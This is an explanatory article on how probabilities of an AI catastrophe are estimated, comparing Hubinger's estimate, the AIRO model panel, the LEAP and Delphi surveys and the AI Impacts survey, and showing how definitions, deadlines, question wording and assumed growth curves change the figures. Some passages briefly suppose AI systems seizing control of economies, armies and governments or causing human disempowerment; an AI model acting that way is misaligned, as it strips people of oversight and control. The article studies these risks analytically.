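# Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and how assumed growth curves change the estimate

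## What the numbers are and where they come from

An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, usually given as a percentage, that advanced AI will kill a large part of humanity or ruin its future. Such estimates come from researchers, forecasters and, lately, AI models. AI researchers have exchanged them for years, mostly among themselves, but in September 2026 one estimate reached a much larger public. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic. On September 8 he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He was answering Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning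 superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He was worried about future systems and called the risk from existing models "low", as Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported.

Two days later the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, put a related question to four AI models: how likely is a catastrophe, with AI as its proximate cause, that kills at least 10% of the world's population by the end of 2030? The median forecast was 0.47%. The figure comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduced a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO).

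Hubinger's probability is more than twenty times the models', partly because the deadlines differ. The same models gave 6% by the end of 2050. Spreading the increase evenly over the two decades between their deadlines gives about 2% by September 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends. The events also differ, but that can only make the gap look smaller. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction, while the models' is for a disaster that kills at least 10% of people. Extinction is one such disaster, so a coherent forecaster can't give it a higher probability. For the same event and deadline, Hubinger and the models would still disagree by a factor of roughly five or more.

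People want such numbers to help them make decisions. In the simplest case, given by the mathematician Timothy Gowers in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), a research program that lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation, since about eight billion people are alive. This benefit depends on the change in the probability, so a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth as much at a risk of 50% as at a risk of 1%. The level of risk matters a great deal when deciding whether to build the technology at all, and people interpret the same figure differently. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

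### Degrees of belief

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes that an event will happen. The chance of dying in a plane crash can be estimated from a century of counted flights, but there are no AI extinctions to count. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, concludes that p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of an AI disaster, is "a hunch with a percent sign". A serious literature supports this objection.

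A forecaster can turn a belief into a number by imagining an urn of 100 balls, some of them red. She adjusts the number of red balls until drawing one seems as likely to her as the event. If she stops at ten, her probability is 10%. Two people with the same evidence may stop at different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake. But each person's probabilities must be consistent with one another. The probabilities of an event and of its absence must add up to 1, and a catastrophe cannot be more likely by 2030 than by 2050.

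Forecasters sometimes write a probability p as odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, and 0.47% to odds of about 1 to 212. Small probabilities nearly equal their odds, but the two diverge sharply near certainty. A probability of 95% is 19 to 1 and 99.99% is 9,999 to 1, so forecasters about five percentage points apart can differ more than 500-fold in their odds.

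Odds also make it easy to see how new evidence should change a belief. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if it is not. Suppose an alarming incident is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. Odds of 1 to 212 become 3 to 212, which raises it from about 0.5% to 1.4%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about what the incident means and still change their probabilities by very different amounts.

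### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a single outcome reveals little about it. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

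Checking calibration requires forecasts whose outcomes are known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock required a forecast to have an objective measure of what happened and a deadline, as Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)*. Extinction has an objective measure, but Harford notes that waiting for the deadline is not a wholly satisfactory way to test the forecast. If humanity is alive in September 2036, that will barely favor one forecast over another, because Hubinger's figure gives survival a chance of up to 90% and the AI models' figures give it about 98%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, found that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts against which to check its methods, even for the milder question of when AI will match human workers. AIRO includes questions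 about smaller harms partly for this reason, since events that kill thousands or cost billions can be observed and may carry some information about larger ones.

Where outcomes do arrive, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a grade. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 10% chance, and who can either admit it or exaggerate:

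- She states 10%: her expected score is 0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09.
- She states 30%: her expected score is 0.1 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.13.

Exaggerating by 0.2 worsens her expected score by 0.04, the square of 0.2. In general, if she believes q and states p, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on what she states, and it is zero when p equals q, so she does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed 10% would get a better expected score by stating 0% (0.10) than by stating 10% (0.18), and every forecaster would do best by rounding her beliefs to 0 or 1.

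The incentive to state one's true belief weakens for rare events. A person who believes 2% and states 0.5% worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.0002, which is too little to deter her. If extinction happens, no one will be left to score the forecasts.

### Where the numbers come from

Published estimates come from individual statements, surveys, structured tournaments and panels, and models built from parts.

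Individual statements get the most attention and have the loosest definitions. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The table lists figures in circulation in September 2026, some of which date from earlier.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Deadline reported | Source |
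|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom) | none | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | above 95% | p(doom) | none | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% | p(doom) | none | Shendruk |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
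| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | about 20% | p(doom) | none | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | none | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no figure; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) | none | Scribner |

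Only Hubinger's entry has both a definite event and a deadline, but it is a lower bound, which a scoring rule cannot grade. The figures also change as people repeat them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's post correctly but then restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which assigns the same risk to less than half the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports Amodei's 25% as a probability of human extinction, a narrower event than the one he described. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

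Other insiders give no number. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in May 2026 of "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that September, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A non-zero chance could mean one in a million or one in two. Insiders see models before the public does, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work for companies that critics accuse of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. A reader cannot tell from a number alone how much it reflects an insider's knowledge and how much it reflects that motive.

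Surveys ask many people the same questions, and each person answers alone. They include researchers who would never post an estimate on X. The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by the research group AI Impacts, polled machine learning researchers; Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cited it as a precedent for Hubinger's figure. Respondents usually have little time, no feedback and nothing at stake. The report on a later survey of thousands of AI researchers, which Shendruk quotes, says there are signs that these experts "are not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions in the survey.

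Tournaments and panels require more of their participants. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together specialists in various dangers and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys its forecasters in successive waves and collects their written reasons along with the numbers. Its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, also collected conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens first, in this case slow or rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). A Delphi study is a similar design in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and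 then revise their own. The research group MIT FutureTech and its partners used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries, who judged 24 categories of AI risk, as reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

AIRO is effectively a panel of AI models. It started with two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Fable 5.1), and the published figure is the unweighted median of their four estimates. The institute can query the models as often as it needs to, so it can get estimates for many events, deadlines and levels of damage, and update them when the news changes.

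Some models break the large question into several smaller ones. The standard example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. He split existential catastrophe into a series of conditions, such as whether AI systems will act as agents with goals of their own, then estimated the probability of each and multiplied. According to the FAQ page *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, his final figure was above 10%, and reviewers who put their own inputs into the same structure got different results. The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. For example, three invented steps of 80%, 50% and 25% give 10%, and raising the last to 50% doubles the result. The inputs are still subjective, but two people can see which ones they disagree about, and a reader can change one to see how it affects the result, which Hubinger's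 post doesn't allow.

### Two measures of AI progress

Many of the inputs depend on how capable AI will be and how soon, which forecasters project mainly from two measures. The first is the time horizon measured by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI attempt the same tasks. The AI succeeds less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to that decline and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A time horizon of eight hours means that the AI completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the AI itself may finish them in minutes. At a stricter success rate, such as 80%, the horizon is shorter.

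The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note, so no single benchmark spans several generations of models. The ECI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so two AIs tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other AIs tested on both.

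Growth means different things on the two measures because their units differ. A time horizon is a length of time, so it can meaningfully double, for example from four hours to eight. The ECI has no natural zero, so a score of 160 is not twice a score of 80, and only differences between scores are meaningful. The same progress can appear as a straight line on the ECI and as an exponential on the time horizon.

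A forecaster who starts from such data reaches a risk number in two steps. First, she assumes a curve for future progress and extends it to find when AI will reach the level she counts as powerful, for instance systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The curve may be exponential (every doubling takes equally long), accelerating (each doubling is faster than the last), or flattening towards a ceiling. If powerful AI is five doublings away, it arrives in 20 months at four months per doubling and in 40 months at eight, but it never arrives if progress flattens early enough. Second, she estimates the probability of a catastrophe given that date. Leaving aside catastrophes that don't require powerful AI, the probability of a catastrophe by a deadline is the probability that powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe by then if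 it does. With a hypothetical 10% for the second factor, an 80% chance of arrival gives a risk of 8%, and a 30% chance gives 3%. The second factor may also depend on the curve. LEAP's forecasters argued in their written reasons that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

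## What counts as a catastrophe

A forecaster has to define the event and the deadline before assuming a growth curve. In May and June 2026, one group of experts gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event and a 2% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe, both by the end of 2050. These estimates are compatible because 50 deaths are enough for the harm event, while the catastrophe requires more than 800 million. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI risk arises when people compare such estimates without stating the events and deadlines they refer to.

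### The LEAP panel

Those experts sit on LEAP, a panel that began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts of the kind policymakers would be most likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists from non-governmental organizations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site.

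The institute designed LEAP as a monthly survey but took about a year to reach the ninth wave. Not every member answers every time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of those experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry, so "expert" here is a broader category than "AI researcher". In the early waves, the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

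In the ninth survey wave reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, the harm event is AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming the event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate for experts of 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The threshold is low enough that one airliner crash caused by an AI system could meet it, since an airliner can carry several times 50 people.

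A global catastrophe is a much larger event, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes one at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts gave these figures without assuming any particular speed of AI progress; they gave lower ones for slow progress and higher ones for rapid progress. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 raises the estimate about 17-fold, and keeping the 2050 deadline but switching to the harm event raises it 31-fold. Estimates from this one survey can therefore differ 200-fold, depending on the event and the deadline.

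### A million deaths or $100 billion

The Delphi study with 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced much higher estimates for the next five years. It ran three anonymous rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to late 2030. Putting 10 points on "catastrophic" meant giving a catastrophe a 10% chance. A catastrophe was defined as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards, the average probability of a catastrophe was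 above 10% in 18 of the 24 risk domains. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). When the experts assumed cost-effective safeguards instead, five domains stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

A risk has to cross only one of the thresholds, and the one for money is far lower than the one for deaths. AIRO's severity scale equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, the $100 billion threshold corresponds to about 45,000 deaths, less than a twentieth of the million that the Delphi scale requires. Saeri and colleagues first set the money threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year.

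Even losses of $100 billion can result from ordinary crime. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. AI accounts for only part of those losses, but an expert who added up five years of AI-assisted fraud worldwide could count it as a catastrophe even if nobody died. This helps explain why false information received 12.8%, though it is unlikely to kill a million people.

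News coverage can easily obscure this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". An expert's forecast of a $150 billion cyberattack with no deaths would also have counted toward that 20%.

A million deaths is far below 10% of humanity. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four natural pandemics in the past hundred years that each killed roughly a million people or more: COVID, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. At that rate, 4% per year, the chance of at least one more in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Over five years it is about 18%, close to the Delphi panel's figures for its worst AI risks. None of the four pandemics killed close to a tenth of humanity. Saeri and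 colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths and produced forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

The domains overlap, so their probabilities should not be combined as if they were independent. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so one disaster can count twice. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one.

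The thresholds don't fully explain the gap between 21.5% and LEAP's 0.3%. LEAP's experts gave a roughly 16% chance that an AI-driven event would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Leaving aside intangible harm, that threshold is lower than the Delphi panel's, yet the panel gave more than 16% to several single domains over a slightly shorter period. The choice of experts probably explains some of the difference. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and asked them to rate only the domains they knew. Each domain had between 34 and 163 raters. The researchers acknowledge that these specialists may be more worried than AI experts in general and less well calibrated than practiced forecasters.

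### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

Leaders in AI safety gave a much higher probability for a much more drastic event. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting of people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks. In February 2026, before the summit, its organizers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half were between 14% and 50%.

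People who consider the risk negligible seldom work on preventing it and are unlikely to attend such a meeting. The 25% therefore reflects the views of a community that formed around this concern, and is weak evidence of how worried AI researchers are in general. The question also did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended civilization for good would count. One respondent said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology like this.

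LEAP's definition of a catastrophe and the safety leaders' definition each include outcomes that the other excludes. A pandemic that kills a billion people but leaves civilization able to recover is a catastrophe only under LEAP's definition. Permanent loss of human control meets the safety leaders' definition even if nobody dies, but in that case it doesn't meet LEAP's. A forecaster could therefore give either event the higher probability without contradiction.

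| Survey | Event | Deadline | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, ninth wave | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | end of 2050 | experts; superforecasters; public | medians 62%; 70%; 35% |
| LEAP, ninth wave | AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | experts | medians 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| LEAP, ninth wave | more than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 2050; 2100 | experts | medians 4.2%; 10% |
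| AIRO, September 2026 | catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, with AI as proximate cause | 2030; 2050; 2100 | four AI models | medians 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, for each AI risk | late 2030 | 272 AI risk specialists, each rating familiar domains | means above 10% in 18 of 24 domains |
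| Summit on Existential Security | human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | before 2100 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | median 25% |

The Delphi results are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, as the safety leaders' 34% and 25% illustrate.

People can agree on a definition of catastrophe and still disagree widely about how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger estimated the probability of the same existential catastrophe by the same deadline. The concerned group gave it 20%, about 170 times the skeptics' 0.12%.

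### Hard cases

A definition that looks precise may be hard to apply to a particular future. Even extinction needs a cut-off. In the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose AI forecasts Hadshar wrote up with the institute, humanity counted as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained.

Disempowerment without deaths is harder to classify. In one hypothetical future, AI systems run the economy, the armies and the governments by 2045, no human group can take back control, and everyone lives comfortably. This future does not meet LEAP's definition of a catastrophe, and it isn't a harm event either unless some large accident or loss happens along the way. AIRO has a separate question for it. The Delphi panel could have called it catastrophic on the grounds of rights or democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues' scale places permanent authoritarian rule alongside one million deaths,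 but they concede that it might belong closer to 100 million.

The adversarial collaboration's definition of existential catastrophe also excludes an AI takeover that leaves a booming economy and a few million surviving humans. The definition covers only extinction, or a period of at least a million years in which either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A forecaster who thought such a takeover likely could truthfully give a low probability of existential catastrophe and still be very worried about AI.

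Philosophers have a broader definition. Nick Bostrom's version, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Comfortable captivity could well qualify, depending on what one thinks a desirable future requires. But Bostrom's wording refers to intelligent life in general, which might include AI systems. If they replaced humanity and flourished, it is unclear whether that would be a catastrophe under this definition. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* refers to humanity instead to avoid this ambiguity.

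The safety leaders had the same difficulty. One would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans of today's kind were around. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. The group's median estimate of 25% therefore combines answers to somewhat different questions.

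Whether an AI-assisted pandemic counts as a catastrophe depends on how many people it kills and whether AI is considered the cause. If a small group uses an AI model to design a virus that kills 20 million people, the death toll is 20 times the Delphi threshold. But that is about a quarter of one percent of humanity, which is too few for LEAP's definition or the safety leaders'. A virus that kills a billion people is clearly large enough for LEAP, but forecasters will still disagree about whether AI caused the catastrophe. LEAP's question covers catastrophes directly caused by AI, and AIRO's covers those with AI as the proximate cause, roughly the cause closest to the harm. Some forecasters will say that the people who released the virus caused the deaths and that the AI was their tool, while others will blame the AI because the group would have failed without it.

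A war fought with AI weapons also raises the question of which deaths to count. The Delphi study's weapons domain includes lethal autonomous weapons. Suppose that a war with such weapons kills 2.5 million people, and that the same war with older weapons would have killed 2 million. The war is a catastrophe on the Delphi scale if all the deaths count, but not if only the half a million that AI added count. The cause is even less clear if an AI early-warning system raises a false alarm and human commanders respond with nuclear missiles.

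In their written reasons, LEAP's forecasters disagreed about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. Those who attributed a larger share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. This disagreement can have only a limited effect on the estimate, because a coherent forecaster cannot give AI-caused catastrophes a higher probability than catastrophes from all causes, for which the median expert's figure was 4.2% by 2050. Even if every respondent had blamed AI for every catastrophe it was involved in, the median of 2% for AI-caused catastrophes could only have roughly doubled.

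## How the form of the question changes the answer

Two surveys that define a catastrophe identically can still get different probabilities if they ask about it differently. AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI is unusually good evidence of this because it randomly assigned researchers to different wordings. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause.

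The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Respondents answered in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, so the results don't show what AI researchers think at the end of 2026. The findings about how wording affects answers are probably less out of date than the forecasts.

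### Four questions about extinction

All respondents received a general question about the long run. They were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

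Each respondent also received one of three versions of a direct question. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent ...". Another specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and a third added a 100-year deadline.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
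| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate for extinction from loss of control was 10%, twice the 5% median for extinction from AI in general, even though loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction. The doubling exaggerates a small difference in the answers. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of people giving at least 10% passes one half. That share was 47% for AI in general and 51% for loss of control. In groups of this size, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of four points.

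The answers to the general question are harder to reconcile with the others. The general question assumed that high-level machine intelligence arrives, and it covered every kind of extremely bad outcome. Both should raise the probability, but only 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 46% across the three direct questions. Nearly everyone answered both types, so at least about one respondent in twelve must have given less than 10% on the general question and at least 10% on a direct one. Those answers are consistent only if the respondents thought AI might destroy humanity without ever reaching high-level machine intelligence. The question format offers a simpler explanation. A respondent who divides 100% among five outcomes can give more to extinction only by giving less to something else, while a direct question draws her attention to extinction alone.

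### Asking for a date or a probability

AI Impacts also asked respondents when AI would reach various milestones, and framed the question in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, which for high-level machine intelligence were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

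The two questions led to forecasts 17 years apart, although both ask about the same curve, which starts near zero and rises over time, and so should give the same answer. Respondents given fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence after 17 years, in 2040, while those given fixed dates reached it after 34 years, in 2057. Fixed dates had also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. In the survey's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that they don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The combined forecast, which is the one people usually cite, is 2047.

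LEAP and AIRO both ask for the probability of a catastrophe by fixed dates. If the form of the question affects estimates for catastrophes as it does for milestones, asking in which year the probability reaches, say, 2% would produce higher near-term estimates.

### Tasks and occupations

The gap was even larger between forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to outperform people at every task, and others forecast "full automation of labor", which requires the same in every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every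 task should be able to do every job. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations without settling on one. The occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through examples may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". They may also have forecast when employers would replace workers, even though they were instructed to consider only feasibility. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

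In a third method, respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. Extending each person's estimate at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This supports the earlier, all-tasks forecast, but only modestly, because the method covers single areas and leaves out any acceleration.

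The wording of the question also changes the risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives by 2047, and multiplies that by the probability that it does. The tasks forecast puts that probability at 50%, so her risk estimate is 5%. The occupations forecast gives a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116. If the probability rises evenly between those years, it is about 15% in 2047, and her risk estimate falls to about 1.5%, less than a third of the estimate from the tasks forecast.

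The answers to some questions don't show the effect of timing at all. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The question about outcomes assumed that the technology arrives and set no deadline, so a respondent who moved its arrival forward by 13 years had no reason to change her answer unless she thought an earlier arrival was more dangerous in itself. The results therefore don't show that researchers see no connection between speed and danger.

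### Who answered

When the preprint came out in January 2024, news outlets reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gathered objections to the questions and the sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to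 humanity's existence.

Dietterich's objection to the assumption applies to the general question. The three direct questions don't contain that assumption, and their medians were just as high or higher. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, since two respondents who both write 5% may have different disasters in mind. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Katja Grace (2025), who leads the survey, partly concedes this. She acknowledges that the results don't show how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment or something else extremely bad. The data didn't fully support the headlines about wiping out humanity. As for the funding, she replies that such money is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of it pays respondents.

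Almost all respondents answered the extinction questions, with 97% answering the general question and 95% answering one of the direct ones. Few people can have left in protest, because 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Some critics also believed that only a handful of people had answered these questions, which Grace attributes to the random assignment. Only about a quarter of respondents saw the version with the 100-year deadline, and a reader who noticed that figure could easily assume that the rest had skipped it.

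The researchers who never started the survey are a bigger concern. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded. With a response rate that low, the result could change greatly if willingness to take part depended on researchers' views. Suppose 40% of researchers would give extinction a 10% chance and the other 60% would give it 1%, so the true median is 1%. If 22.5% of the more worried group and 10% of the less worried group respond, the overall response rate is 15%, as in the survey, but the more worried group makes up 60% of respondents and the median is 10%.

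Grace has good evidence that nothing on this scale happened. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50, which gave people without strong views a reason to take part. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. The strongest evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have filled in the survey because of their convictions about the subject.

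Women responded to the survey at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so representing them proportionally would raise the estimate. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey also left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Reweighting the existing responses can't correct for that omission.

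The 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject is reassuring about the sample, but less reassuring about the answers. These respondents may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their numbers.

### Worries and policy preferences

Surveys that don't ask for probabilities can give a very different impression. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Based on the replies, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that researchers are not especially concerned about that threat.

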